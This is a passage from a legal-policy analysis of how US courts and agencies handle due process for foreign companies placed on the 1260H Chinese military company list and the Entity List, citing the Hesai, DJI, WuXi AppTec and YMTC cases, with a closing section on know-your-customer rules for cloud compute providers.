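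The court extended the procedure to a business deal in 2014. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese executives, had bought four small firms with plans for wind farms in Oregon, close to a Navy training range. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency group that screens foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Nobody had shown Ralls the evidence. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* the judges held that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it, even though the final order came from the President.

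### Which foreign companies can claim these rights

Ralls was an American corporation, so nobody doubted that the Constitution protected it. But most companies that AI restrictions affect are foreign, and foreigners outside the United States generally have no rights under its Constitution. The Supreme Court said so in 2020, in a case about overseas groups that took American aid money. Foreigners can acquire rights by entering the country and developing "substantial connections" with it, a phrase from *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990). In that case, the Court ruled against a Mexican suspect after American agents searched his homes in Mexico without a warrant.

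The D.C. Circuit has never set the minimum ties to the United States that a foreign group needs to claim due process, but its terrorism cases give some idea of them. In 1999 it rejected constitutional claims by the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (PMOI) because the group had neither property nor a presence in the country. It accepted them in 2001, after the State Department had begun treating the PMOI and the National Council of Resistance of Iran as one organisation. The council had an office in Washington, and the PMOI claimed an interest in a small bank account. In 2002 the court rejected an Irish republican group's claim because the group itself owned nothing in the country, although its American supporters had rented post office boxes and used a bank account there.

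Companies on the 1260H list have an advantage in showing US connections. Congress confined the list to companies that operate "directly or indirectly" in the United States, so the department must find an American presence before listing a company, and its lawyers would find it awkward to tell a court that the same company has no connections. When Hesai sued together with its subsidiary Hesai, Inc., the D.C. Circuit observed that corporations are "persons" and went straight to what Hesai had lost. The department has sometimes concluded that a listed company has no American business. It dropped ten names in June 2026 for that reason, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026).

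Other AI controls can apply to companies with no presence in the United States. A Chinese laboratory that trains its models on rented servers in Malaysia, with no American office, staff or bank account, probably has no due process claim. If it has a small subsidiary in California, the subsidiary has rights, but they do not automatically extend to the parent. In the 2020 case the justices treated separately incorporated affiliates as separate parties, even when they shared a name and a mission. The parent would need its own connections to the United States, and no court has decided whether a contract with an American cloud provider is enough.

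A company without constitutional rights may still be able to challenge a blacklisting under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that lets courts set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or lacks evidence. The law also protects foreign companies, but it does not by itself give a company the right to see the evidence and respond before the agency decides.

### Why Hesai had a claim and DJI did not

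A company that can invoke the Constitution must also show that the listing took something the Constitution protects, and a damaged reputation alone is not enough. In 1971 the Supreme Court sided with a Wisconsin woman after the police chief posted notices in every liquor shop in town forbidding the owners to sell to her. Five years later, in *Paul v. Davis*, it ruled against a man whose picture the police had put on a flyer of "active shoplifters". The government had harmed both people's reputations, but the woman had also lost her legal right to buy alcohol like everyone else in town.

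Lawyers call this the "stigma-plus" test, and a company can pass it in two ways in the D.C. Circuit. It can show that the government damaged its reputation and also took away a legal right, for example by automatically excluding it from a category of government contracts. Or it can show that the stigma is so severe that it "broadly precludes" the company from its trade.

To show harm beyond its reputation, Hesai relied on the contract ban that comes with a listing. The government did not dispute that the label "Chinese military company" hurts a firm's reputation, but it argued that Hesai had not named any contract it wanted. The judges answered that being disqualified from competing for contracts is itself the loss. Likewise, nobody in the Wisconsin case had asked whether the woman planned to buy a drink.

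DJI's lawyers argued only that the listing shut it out of its trade, since two major clients had stopped buying and several states had banned their agencies from using its drones. The judges compared DJI with a dairy company whose case their court had decided in 1980. Nearly all of the dairy's sales were to the government, and an official finding that it "lacked integrity" had effectively put it out of business. DJI sells drones to hobbyists, companies and governments around the world, and according to testimony before a congressional commission it held 90% of the global consumer market. Its losses fell well short of the dairy's. This argument suits small firms with few customers, because a large firm usually survives the listing and so cannot show that it was shut out of its trade.

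DJI's brief mentioned that it could not sell to the Defense Department, but its lawyers did not build an argument on that, so the court treated the point as abandoned. Judge Bradley Garcia wrote both opinions, and Hesai won on the argument that DJI had not developed. The department listed DJI again in June 2026, and DJI could presumably raise the contract ban in a challenge to that listing.

A rule that forbids every supplier to sell advanced chips to a named company looks more like the notice in the Wisconsin liquor shops than a ban on government contracts does. A company with enough American connections should therefore have an easier argument on this part of the test than Hesai had.

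### Why "national security" did not excuse the silence

The department had two arguments for not warning Hesai. The first was that the list serves national security. The judges rejected this argument quickly because the Secretary of State had already tried it in 2001. National security can change what the government must disclose, but it does not by itself justify keeping the whole decision secret until it is final.

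The department also made a more serious argument, that a warned company might hide its ties to the Chinese state by spinning off assets or concealing its owners. Courts have long allowed the government to act first when a warning would defeat the purpose, as when police seize a yacht that could sail out of reach. But the department only described what companies in general might do and offered nothing specific about Hesai. Hesai's shares trade publicly, which makes its ownership harder to hide. Hesai also already knew of the department's interest, because it had been on the list since January 2024 and the decision in dispute was a second listing that October.

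Some of this reasoning is specific to Hesai. A privately held company that has never been on a list, and whose shareholders outsiders cannot trace, would have more to gain from an early warning. The ruling still lets the government act without warning in such a case, but the agency needs evidence about that particular company.

The lower court had upheld the listing because Hesai had not shown what it would have said in reply to a warning. The D.C. Circuit reversed. It had taken a similar approach in 2001, when it ruled for the Iranian groups even though it admitted it had no reason to think they could have changed the Secretary's mind. An agency that skips a required procedure altogether cannot call the error harmless if there is any doubt about its effect. The department had added new grounds and new evidence in October 2024, and Hesai had no chance to answer them before the decision was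 final.

This makes a due process claim easier to win, but winning achieves little. The judges sent the decision back to the department and left the 2024 listing in force, as they had done for the Iranian groups. They set no deadline. By then the department had put Hesai on its June 2026 list, and the judges remarked that the department might already have repeated the failure. They refused to treat the new list as a reason to drop the case, because a renewed listing does not automatically end a lawsuit over the old one if the old one may still be hurting the company or the government may do the same thing again. Without that rule, the department could escape review by publishing a new list every year.

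### Every word but the heading

DJI lost its due process claim but partly won under the Administrative Procedure Act. The department had given DJI a report on the January 2025 listing, but had blacked out all the text in the section headed "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base".

The lower court did not read the secret version. It relied instead on other parts of the public file and the arguments of the government's lawyers to conclude that DJI did contribute. Garcia called this a plain violation of the *Chenery* rule, named after a pair of 1940s Supreme Court decisions about the stock market regulator. The rule lets a court uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency itself gave. The blacked-out text might have had nothing to do with the facts the lawyers cited. The D.C. Circuit therefore told the lower court to reconsider, and said it could read the classified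 report this time.

DJI's other arguments under the same law failed, which shows how little evidence a listing needs. A Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI, along with more than 1,600 others, as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", and the department relied on a news article about the subsidies and tax breaks that such centres receive. DJI objected that the article did not prove it had received any. The judges thought it was reasonable to infer that it had, and gave no weight to a denial that appeared only in its lawyers' brief. Advance notice matters more because courts generally look only at the file the agency had when it decided, so a company that first learns of an accusation in court is too late to add its own evidence.

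DJI also complained that the department had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which, it said, had the same recognition. The D.C. Circuit rejected the complaint because the department had never considered those three companies, and the judges would not require it to search worldwide for comparable firms before listing one. A similar complaint won Bank Mellat its case in the UK Supreme Court, but there the UK Treasury knew that other Iranian banks were operating in London.

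### How American courts handle secret evidence

The procedure from the terrorism cases covers only unclassified evidence. The government may show the classified part to the judge alone, and since December 2024 the 1260H law has expressly allowed this. Two courts outside Washington have required more, both in cases about American charities.

In February 2006 the Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, a charity in Toledo, Ohio, while investigating whether it was funding Hamas. In *KindHearts v. Geithner* (2009) a federal judge in Ohio ruled that the freeze was unconstitutional, partly because the Treasury had told the charity so little about the case against it. He wanted the government to declassify or summarise the secret material where it could. Where it could do neither, the charity's lawyers could apply for security clearance and read the documents under a court order not to reveal them.

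*Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012) concerned the Oregon branch of a Saudi charity. The Treasury had three reasons for listing it and for years disclosed only one, so the charity had to guess at the others. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, applied the *Mathews* balance. It held that the Treasury should have given its reasons promptly and should have offered an unclassified summary or let a cleared lawyer see the file, unless it had a reason not to in that case. Writing a summary takes an agency little effort, but giving a cleared lawyer access takes more time, and some files may be too sensitive to show even to that lawyer.

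The charity still stayed on the list, because the Ninth Circuit examined the evidence and concluded that a better procedure would not have changed the result. The D.C. Circuit refuses to speculate about that when a party has had no chance to reply at all, so a company in Hesai's position might have lost in the Ninth Circuit.

Neither ruling goes as far as the European "gist" rule, which requires a government to drop any allegation it will not outline. American judges have asked agencies to summarise evidence when they reasonably can, but an agency with a good reason not to can still use the evidence. In 2010, in the PMOI's case, the D.C. Circuit said it had not yet decided whether the government could base a listing mainly on material the listed party had never seen. In each earlier case, the unclassified file had been enough to support the listing.

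DJI's case could force that decision. The only explanation for the finding that DJI "contributes" is in the secret report, and the lower court will have to consider whether the company or its lawyers should get some access to it. The court could still avoid the issue, because the appeals judges only assumed that the law requires a separate finding of contribution, as both sides had agreed that it did.

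### A one-sentence reason and the file behind it

The January 2025 list of Chinese military companies gave no reasons for listing any company. Congress had just changed the law to require them, and the June 2026 list was the first to comply. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) explains most designations in a sentence or two. The only reason given for Tencent is that it is "indirectly affiliated with the PLA", the Chinese army. Alibaba and Baidu are listed for their affiliation with a ministry and with the commission that manages state-owned companies.

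These entries identify the part of the law that the department applied, which helps a company's lawyers, but they mostly leave out the facts. Tencent cannot tell from its entry whether the evidence is a shareholder, a customer or a research paper, so it cannot know what to rebut. The EU's top court threw out one allegation against Kadi for naming no firms, people or dates, and that allegation was more detailed than Tencent's entry.

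WuXi AppTec does laboratory work and manufacturing for drug companies, with six sites in the United States and more than 1,000 customers there. The Defense Department's blacklist entry for the company linked it to the state-assets commission, a defence technology agency and the Chinese army. The entry was based on an internal report dated 29 May 2026, which WuXi first saw after it sued. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared the report with its sources and found that all three links rested on misreadings.

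The department had concluded that a state-owned aircraft maker held 5.32% of WuXi through an investment fund. But according to the web posts it relied on, WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the fund. WuXi calculated that the fund's holding was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of the company, while a 5.32% stake would have been worth some $850 million. The judge called the department's claim "flat-out wrong".

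The other two links came from a Chinese government table of approved drug studies. The department reported that WuXi had received the approvals and conducted the studies with universities under the defence agency and with an army hospital. But the table lists WuXi only as a "third-party laboratory". The approvals went to others, mostly global drug companies, and the applicant for the study at the army hospital was Novo Nordisk of Denmark. The University of Michigan was the applicant for a study at a hospital affiliated with Peking University, one of the universities the department had cited against WuXi. The judge observed that the department's logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company.

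WuXi could have corrected all of this in a short letter. It briefed department officials in August 2024, answered their written questions, met them again in November 2025, and wrote to the deputy secretary on the day of the listing, but it had not seen the accusations it was defending itself against. It also did not know at the November meeting that the deputy secretary had told Congress in October that WuXi belonged on the list. In 2008, the PMOI could likewise submit anything it liked to officials who had not shown it their evidence.

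Boasberg ruled only on the errors and did not decide WuXi's due process claim. He accepted that courts owe the government great deference on national security, but he would not defer to a misstatement of what a document contains. The same year, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a California court similarly described the record behind the government's action against Anthropic as "slim".

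### Xiaomi, Luokung and a wider law

The department had lost two similar cases in 2021, over an older list that barred Americans from investing in the companies on it. That March, Judge Rudolph Contreras, of the same Washington court, blocked the listing of the smartphone maker Xiaomi. The department had relied on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and artificial intelligence and on a Chinese ministry's award to its founder. Contreras noted that both technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics and that some 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award, including the head of an infant formula company. Boasberg later repeated that ruling's phrase that the department's errors "do not inspire confidence".

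In May 2021 Contreras blocked the listing of Luokung, a mapping company. The law then covered companies "affiliated with" the Chinese army or government. In both cases he read that phrase to require something close to effective control, which evidence of ordinary business ties did not show. The government gave up on both listings, and neither company was on the replacement list that June.

Congress then made such cases harder for companies to win. In December 2024 it added "affiliated with" to the 1260H criteria, defined as "in close formal or informal association", which is much looser than control. It also made certain honours from the Chinese government a ground for listing. The award to Xiaomi's founder was weak evidence in 2021, but in June 2026 the department listed Autel Robotics solely because of the state support that came with its designation as a "Little Giant", a label China gives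 to promising specialist manufacturers. A company that holds such a label has few facts to dispute. The EU did much the same to the Iranian shipping line, widening its criteria after losing to it in court.

WuXi won under the wider law because the department got the facts wrong. A correct account of the same laboratory work might have been enough to justify the listing. Boasberg doubted that the law covers "indirect" affiliation but left that question open. He told the department that it could list WuXi again if it described the evidence accurately and explained why that evidence met the test.

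### Who actually gets off the list

| | WuXi AppTec | DJI | Hesai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 7 August 2026, district court | 14 August 2026, D.C. Circuit | 18 August 2026, D.C. Circuit |
| Due process claim | Not decided | Lost | Won |
| Why it won | The department misread its sources | The department blacked out a whole finding | The department gave no notice and no chance to reply |
| What the court ordered | The department may not enforce the listing during the lawsuit | The lower court must reconsider | The department must decide again, with notice |
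| On the June 2026 list | Yes, until November | Yes | Yes |

Only WuXi has come off the list. It had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a decision while the lawsuit continues, and had to prove that the listing was doing harm no later ruling could repair. Within weeks, customers had cancelled contracts, moved programmes to competitors and paused new work. The government argued that these early losses were too small to matter against WuXi's annual revenue of $6.7 billion. Boasberg disagreed because the losses were growing and WuXi could not sue the government for damages. He also doubted that the customers would return. A drug company that switches laboratories has to validate its processes again and may have to file new papers with the regulator, so it is unlikely to switch back. A company that has moved its AI systems to another cloud provider might also decide not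 to switch back, though moving those systems may be quicker.

The department removed WuXi from the list on 9 November, three months after the injunction. The removal does not prevent the department from relisting the company on "additional or supplementary grounds", according to the official notice quoted in Zhang (2026), *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. WuXi's shares opened more than 6% higher in Hong Kong the day after the removal.

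Xiaomi and Luokung also got off a list by showing the evidence was poor. Hesai, like the Iranian groups in 2001, proved the procedure was unfair but stayed on. Fair procedure can help a company challenge the evidence, because one that sees the file early can point out errors without going to court. But the D.C. Circuit's remedy gives the government little reason to hurry. After its 2010 victory, the PMOI waited more than two years and needed a second court order to get an answer.

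Under the June 2026 notice, listed companies may ask for reconsideration by sending a detailed statement with supporting evidence. They may argue that the listing lacked a sufficient basis or that circumstances have changed. The department did not promise to show them its own evidence first, and it set no deadline for a reply. DJI had asked for removal after its first listing, and the department refused and listed it again. Congress did set a deadline for a separate list of "biotechnology companies of concern", whose products and services federal agencies and their contractors will have to avoid. The White House budget office must answer a request to leave that list within 90 days, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

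The budget office is due to publish its first biotechnology list by 18 December 2026. A company can be listed because it is on the 1260H list, which WuXi has now left, or because of findings that it acts for a foreign adversary's government and poses a risk to national security. WuXi could therefore still be named without a new decision from the Defense Department.

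## How does a company get onto the Entity List, and how does it get off?

DJI and WuXi AppTec won their cases under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company on the Entity List can't use that law, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from it, so most of the company's protection has to come from the government's own procedure.

### How a name goes on

The End-User Review Committee makes every decision about the list. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any of these departments can propose a company. The chair circulates the proposal, the committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to wait, and a majority is enough to add the company. A department that disagrees with the result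 can take it to a more senior committee, then to a review board, and finally to the President. The company takes no part in this process, and the rules don't require anyone to tell it that a vote is coming.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports* (2008) set the standard of evidence. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. The company need not have broken any US law, and its conduct need not have involved American goods. The rule gives five examples of such activities, including supporting terrorists and obstructing an inspection, but other conduct can also count.

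In 1968, the Supreme Court used the words "specific and articulable facts" to describe what a police officer needs to stop and frisk someone in the street. The "reasonable cause" required for a listing may be a somewhat higher standard, but it supports a restriction with no end date rather than a stop of a few minutes.

Businesses complained in 2008 that the criteria for listing were too vague. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that nobody could describe in advance every act that might harm American interests. One commenter, a former government employee who had worked on licence applications, warned that much of the intelligence in such cases was poor or out of date. The commenter wanted the committee to use only reports less than two years old that the Director of National Intelligence had certified. BIS refused because a fixed limit might keep out reliable information.

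The list cannot include "U.S. persons", so the Pittsburgh start-up from the earlier example could not appear on it. This rule keeps the companies with the clearest constitutional rights off the list.

### What the company gets to read

BIS lists a company by publishing an amendment to the export regulations in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. The amendment states the company's name and addresses, which goods now need a licence, and how officials will treat applications. Usually a licence is required for everything subject to the export regulations, and officials apply a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse an application unless the supplier persuades them otherwise.

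The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added 32 entities that September, among them several Chinese chip companies. The restrictions applied from 12 September, four days before the text appeared in the Federal Register. Suppliers could complete only those deliveries that were already on their way. The published reasons varied a great deal in detail:

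| Companies | Published reason | What they could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GMC Semiconductor and Jicun Semiconductor | They acquired American chipmaking equipment, without a licence, for two named companies in the SMIC group that were already on the list | Whether they bought the equipment, where it went, and whether anyone had a licence |
| Six Fudan Microelectronics and related companies, and Sino IC Technology | They acquired or tried to acquire American goods "in support of China's military modernization", took part in China's advanced computing and chip sectors, and directly supplied the military, government and security services | Whether they supplied the military, but hardly whether they are in the chip business |
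| Four NetForward companies | They "pose a risk" of getting around export controls and passing goods to listed parties | Almost nothing |

GMC and Jicun could answer the accusation against them with purchase records and a photograph of a factory floor. The notice does not identify the machines or the dates, but it names the recipients, which is more than the EU told Kadi about the Albanian firms. The Fudan entry combines an accusation with a statement that the company takes part in the chip sector, which is true of any chip company. BIS separately accused Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics of supplying technology to Russian military users, a serious charge that the company could try to disprove if it knew the customer, the product or the year. BIS also extended the licence requirement for Shanghai Fudan and Sino IC to some goods made outside the United States, because both help produce high-performance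 chips, including chips for AI.

The published reason for listing NetForward includes no past act that the company could deny. It also leaves out the word "significant", though the regulation requires a "significant" risk. The committee must have had specific facts, but the rules don't require it to publish them.

### Refused licences and private letters

BIS gives more procedural protection when it refuses an individual licence than when it adds a company to the Entity List, even though a listing can cut the company off from all its American suppliers at once. A supplier applies for a licence to ship particular goods to a particular buyer. If officials intend to refuse, the export regulations require them to give the supplier reasons and twenty days to reply, and the supplier can appeal within the Commerce Department. The buyer has no formal part in either procedure.

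BIS can also require a single exporter to get a licence for certain goods, customers or destinations by sending it an "is informed" letter, without publishing anything. In April 2025 the government restricted exports of certain companies' AI chips, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Nvidia told investors that month that the government now required a licence to send its H20 chip to China. Nvidia's Chinese customers were not publicly accused of anything, but they also had no published decision to contest.

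### Getting off

A listed company can ask for removal by writing to the committee's chair with any supporting evidence. The Commerce Department estimates that a request takes about 15 hours to prepare and expects about 20 respondents, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Entity List Removal Requests* (2026). Both figures also cover the less severe Unverified List.

The departments then vote, and removal must be unanimous. Until 2011, the UN's Al-Qaida committee also made it easy to add names to its list and hard to remove them. Suppose a company is on the Entity List by mistake, and each of the four departments has an 80% chance of recognising the mistake. If they judge independently, all four will agree on removal only 41% of the time, while at least three will agree 82% of the time. Real departments share information, so the gap is probably smaller, but requiring unanimity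 still makes a mistake harder to undo. A department that favours removal can appeal to the more senior bodies, which don't need to be unanimous, but the company cannot.

The committee's reply must state its decision and that the decision is final, but no rule requires it to explain a refusal. The company cannot appeal a refusal within the Commerce Department. It cannot appeal the original listing there either, because the listing is an amendment to the regulations.

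The 30-day voting limit also applies to removal requests, but it starts when the chair circulates the request, after BIS has reviewed it internally. Moloney (2025), in the law review article *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, found that Hefei Bitland, a Chinese electronics company listed in July 2020, stayed on the list for four years, and that three other companies stayed on it for about three years. These periods run from listing to removal. Some companies may have waited a long time before applying, so the dates don't show how long the committee took to decide a request.

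The committee seems to respond to promises and reforms. In November 2025 it removed one Chinese entity, along with six aliases of another, after commitments to improve export compliance (KPMG, *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List*, 2025). An earlier notice removed a company listed under six countries after it had reformed its governance and business, and a Chinese entity that had dissolved (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *exports restricted to 26 entities*). A company that has stopped its wrongdoing therefore has a fairly clear way to persuade the committee, while one that did nothing wrong has less to offer and may not know which fact to correct.

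The committee also reviews the whole list once a year without waiting for requests, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. It checks whether the reasons for each listing still apply and whether names and addresses are correct. The September 2025 notice corrected typographical errors in 27 existing entries.

### How many go on, and how many come off

Miller & Chevalier count 82 additions to the Entity List in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October, and one removal, in November. The count leaves out January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) named 16 companies in China and Singapore. Three of the October additions are addresses listed without a company name (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Additions to the Entity List*, October 2025). Excluding those addresses, the notices added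 at least 156 companies and institutions in one year.

BIS made no additions to or removals from the Entity List in the first half of 2026. Miller & Chevalier cite staff turnover and a long government shutdown among the reasons for the agency's generally low activity, and describe export controls as increasingly a tool of foreign policy. Trade talks with China had already led BIS to suspend its rule on affiliates. Diplomacy may also explain the lack of changes to the Entity List, though Miller & Chevalier don't make that claim. If it does, the timing of a listing depends partly on matters that no company could address in a reply.

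Additions resumed by 23 November 2026, when BIS filed a rule listing three companies under Malaysia, three under Singapore and one under Thailand. All seven face a presumption of denial on licence applications for any item subject to the export regulations. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), which quotes the rule, BIS's only stated ground is the "significant risk" that the companies are or will be involved in diverting advanced computing goods to unauthorised users, and the rule does not allege that any diversion took place.

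Even the locations are in dispute. Malaysia acknowledges only two of the three companies listed under its name, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 (*美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家*, 2026). The third is probably PT Megaspeed International, since "PT" usually denotes an Indonesian limited company.

One of the Singapore companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", denied that Apex had diverted any restricted chips, and promised to "seek all legal avenues", according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026). That denial would not settle the matter, because BIS listed Apex for what it might do.

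### Why the courts mostly stay out

A listed company can sue, but on few grounds. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts export control decisions from the usual judicial review of an agency's evidence and reasoning. The company can still argue that the listing violates the Constitution or that BIS exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

In July 2020, BIS listed Changji Esquel, which spun cotton yarn in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, over forced labour by members of Muslim minorities. Esquel argued that BIS had no power to list a company for human rights abuses. The Act tells the government to list foreign threats in line with a paragraph that covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure, but not human rights.

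In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government. Because the usual review was unavailable, Esquel had to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. The judges found no such prohibition. The Act also allows the Secretary of Commerce to take other actions necessary to carry it out, and it lists protecting human rights among its aims. According to Moloney, the judges thought it unreasonable to expect a statute to list every power of an agency.

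This test does little to help a company that disputes the facts behind its listing. A judge could correct the Defense Department's errors about WuXi under the Administrative Procedure Act. But if BIS made a similar error in adding a company to the Entity List, it would probably still be acting within its powers, and the listing would stand.

Moloney expects more challenges now that the Supreme Court has ruled, in *Loper Bright* (2024), that judges must interpret statutes for themselves and need not accept an agency's reasonable reading. But Moloney thinks BIS would usually win, because the Act uses "national security" broadly, in connection with everything from nuclear weapons to industrial leadership. The ruling may matter even less than that, because the justices based it on the Administrative Procedure Act, which doesn't govern these listings, and because the Esquel test requires a company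 to show a clear violation, not just a better reading of the statute.

### YMTC asks for the file

In December 2022 BIS added Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a large Chinese maker of memory chips, to the Entity List, together with its Japanese subsidiary and 34 others. According to the public reasons described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *export restrictions imposed on 36 entities*, most of the group had acquired or tried to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernisation. To find out what the committee had read, YMTC's law firm, Husch Blackwell, requested the final proposal and its attachments in September 2023 under the Freedom of Information Act, which anyone can use, including people without US constitutional rights.

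BIS found 553 pages and at first withheld all of them. It later released ten pages in full, 124 in part, and then seven more. Even after a lawsuit, the firm had seen about a quarter of the file, much of it redacted. WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025) reports how Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington assessed the agency's two justifications that October.

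BIS first argued that the material was top secret and that releasing it would cause "grave damage" to national security. Bates found this inadequate because the agency had not explained why release would cause that damage. BIS also relied on a confidentiality clause in the Export Control Reform Act, which it read as covering practically anything connected with the committee's work. Bates thought that reading too broad, noting that Congress had written a policy of transparency into the same Act and had once refused the Commerce Department's request to exempt "all information" under an earlier law.

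But he did not order BIS to hand over the file. He denied both sides judgment and declined to read the disputed pages himself at that stage. Almost three years after the listing, YMTC's lawyers were still arguing about access to the case against it. A complete victory would give the company documents to use in a removal request, but it would not take YMTC off the list.

### The case for speed and secrecy

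BIS doesn't warn companies and wait for a reply before listing them, because the owners could use the time to place orders and register new companies. Listed companies have set up new ones to keep buying, and BIS explained in the Federal Register that it had to publish rule after rule to add them. BIS also withholds some evidence that comes from intelligence services, or from suppliers who would stop talking if their customers could read what they had said.

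In 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security also argued that without a flexible list of names, it would have to control whole countries or whole categories of goods, which would hurt many more innocent buyers. This concern is serious for AI, because officials who find individual listings too slow could write more rules like the November 2026 one on rented computing power.

The government had little need to surprise Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the November 2026 listings. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents, working with the Singapore police, inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. On 17 November 2026, six days before BIS filed the listing, the Commerce and Justice departments described the investigation in a public statement. Bot Mutiny found no report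 of criminal charges. By then Megaspeed would have learned little from a warning beyond the grounds for its listing. Nothing comparable is public about Apex, so the government may have had a better reason to list it without warning.

The need for surprise ends when the listing takes effect, so it can't explain why the committee may refuse a removal request years later without giving reasons. The need for secrecy can justify withholding a source's name or an intercepted message for a long time, but it's harder to see why it should cover the date of a shipment the company itself received.

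### Moloney's proposals

Moloney wants BIS to keep its broad powers and argues that being more open would help it do so. Moloney recommends that the committee publish the facts that make a company a risk, cite the provision of the Act it relies on, and name the department whose concerns led to the listing. The committee would also report to Congress and the public every year, as the committee that screens foreign investment does. When Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker, was listed in 2018, the published reason was a significant risk of activities that could harm national security, but Moloney thinks the likely concern was the survival of American chipmakers. A company in that position could spend years improving its export compliance without addressing the real objection.

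Moloney would replace the 30-day limit with a more realistic 60 days and hire more people, noting that a government directory listed only three staff for the committee. A longer limit would do little by itself, because companies have no way to enforce the current one. More staff would probably help more, but BIS has other priorities. Its 2026 budget included an extra $44 million for enforcement and technology protection, and Miller & Chevalier report that it has been hiring mainly agents and overseas officers.

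Publishing the facts would be the most valuable of these changes, since a company that knows the accusation can answer it in a removal request. The committee would need some time to write them up and would sometimes face a difficult decision about what to declassify. The proposals don't include a warning before listing or a reviewer from outside the committee. They also keep the unanimous vote, so a single department could still block the removal of a company that had rebutted every published fact.

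### Could the August 2026 rulings reach this list?

DJI's and WuXi's victories don't carry over to the Entity List, because they depended on the Administrative Procedure Act, from which Congress exempted BIS. Hesai's does in principle, because the D.C. Circuit based it on the Constitution. The Supreme Court allowed a similar claim in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), brought by a CIA employee dismissed after telling the agency he was gay. Judges couldn't review the dismissal under the Act, but the Court held that he could still bring constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. Section 1762 doesn't mention constitutional claims either, and the Esquel ruling, which concerned the agency's powers, left open the question of notice.

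The main obstacle would be showing connections to the United States, because the Entity List, unlike the 1260H list, also covers companies that do no business there. Many of those companies would probably lose before a judge reached the question of notice.

A company that got past this point would still have to show that it had lost a legal right as well as its reputation. The government could cite a 1904 case about tea imports, in which the Supreme Court said that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. The company could answer that it is objecting to BIS publicly labelling it a threat and taking away the legal status that every unlisted buyer has, not claiming a right to buy chips. That is close to the argument that worked for Hesai. The company's argument seems stronger than the government's, but no appeals court has yet applied the Hesai ruling to export controls.

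The government would also have a stronger argument for urgency than it did in Hesai's case, because BIS can point to actual schemes in which listed companies hid behind new ones. The D.C. Circuit would still want evidence about the particular company.

Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, could become the test case. Alibaba has American investors and the money for a long lawsuit, but BIS listed only Apex. Apex would therefore need American connections of its own, and Alibaba would have to show some loss other than being listed. If Apex won on the lack of notice, the judges would probably leave it on the list while BIS reconsidered, as they did with Hesai. But BIS would first have to show Apex the unclassified evidence against it, which is what YMTC's lawyers have been trying to get in their own case since 2023.

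## What goes wrong when cloud providers must check and refuse customers?

A customer refused by a cloud provider may never learn that a government rule led to the refusal, whereas a company on the Entity List can find its name in the Federal Register. The government sets the rule and the penalty, the provider decides who is too risky, and the customer deals with the provider's sales department. Banks have worked this way for decades, so there is decent evidence of what happens to lawful customers.

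### An idea borrowed from banks

Since 2003 American banks have had to check the identity of everyone who opens an account, under a law that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They must also report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. In October 2023 the AI policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out compute, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They thought this duty could be more precise than a ban on chip exports. A government has little control over a chip once it leaves the country, but a provider can limit how much compute a customer rents and switch it off at any time. Providers would report high-risk customers above a compute threshold to the government, which would adjust the threshold as the technology changed. Egan and Heim wanted the threshold to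 leave ordinary developers alone.

Cloud providers can cut off a customer at any time, which makes the scheme useful for security but also means that a mistake can interrupt a training run.

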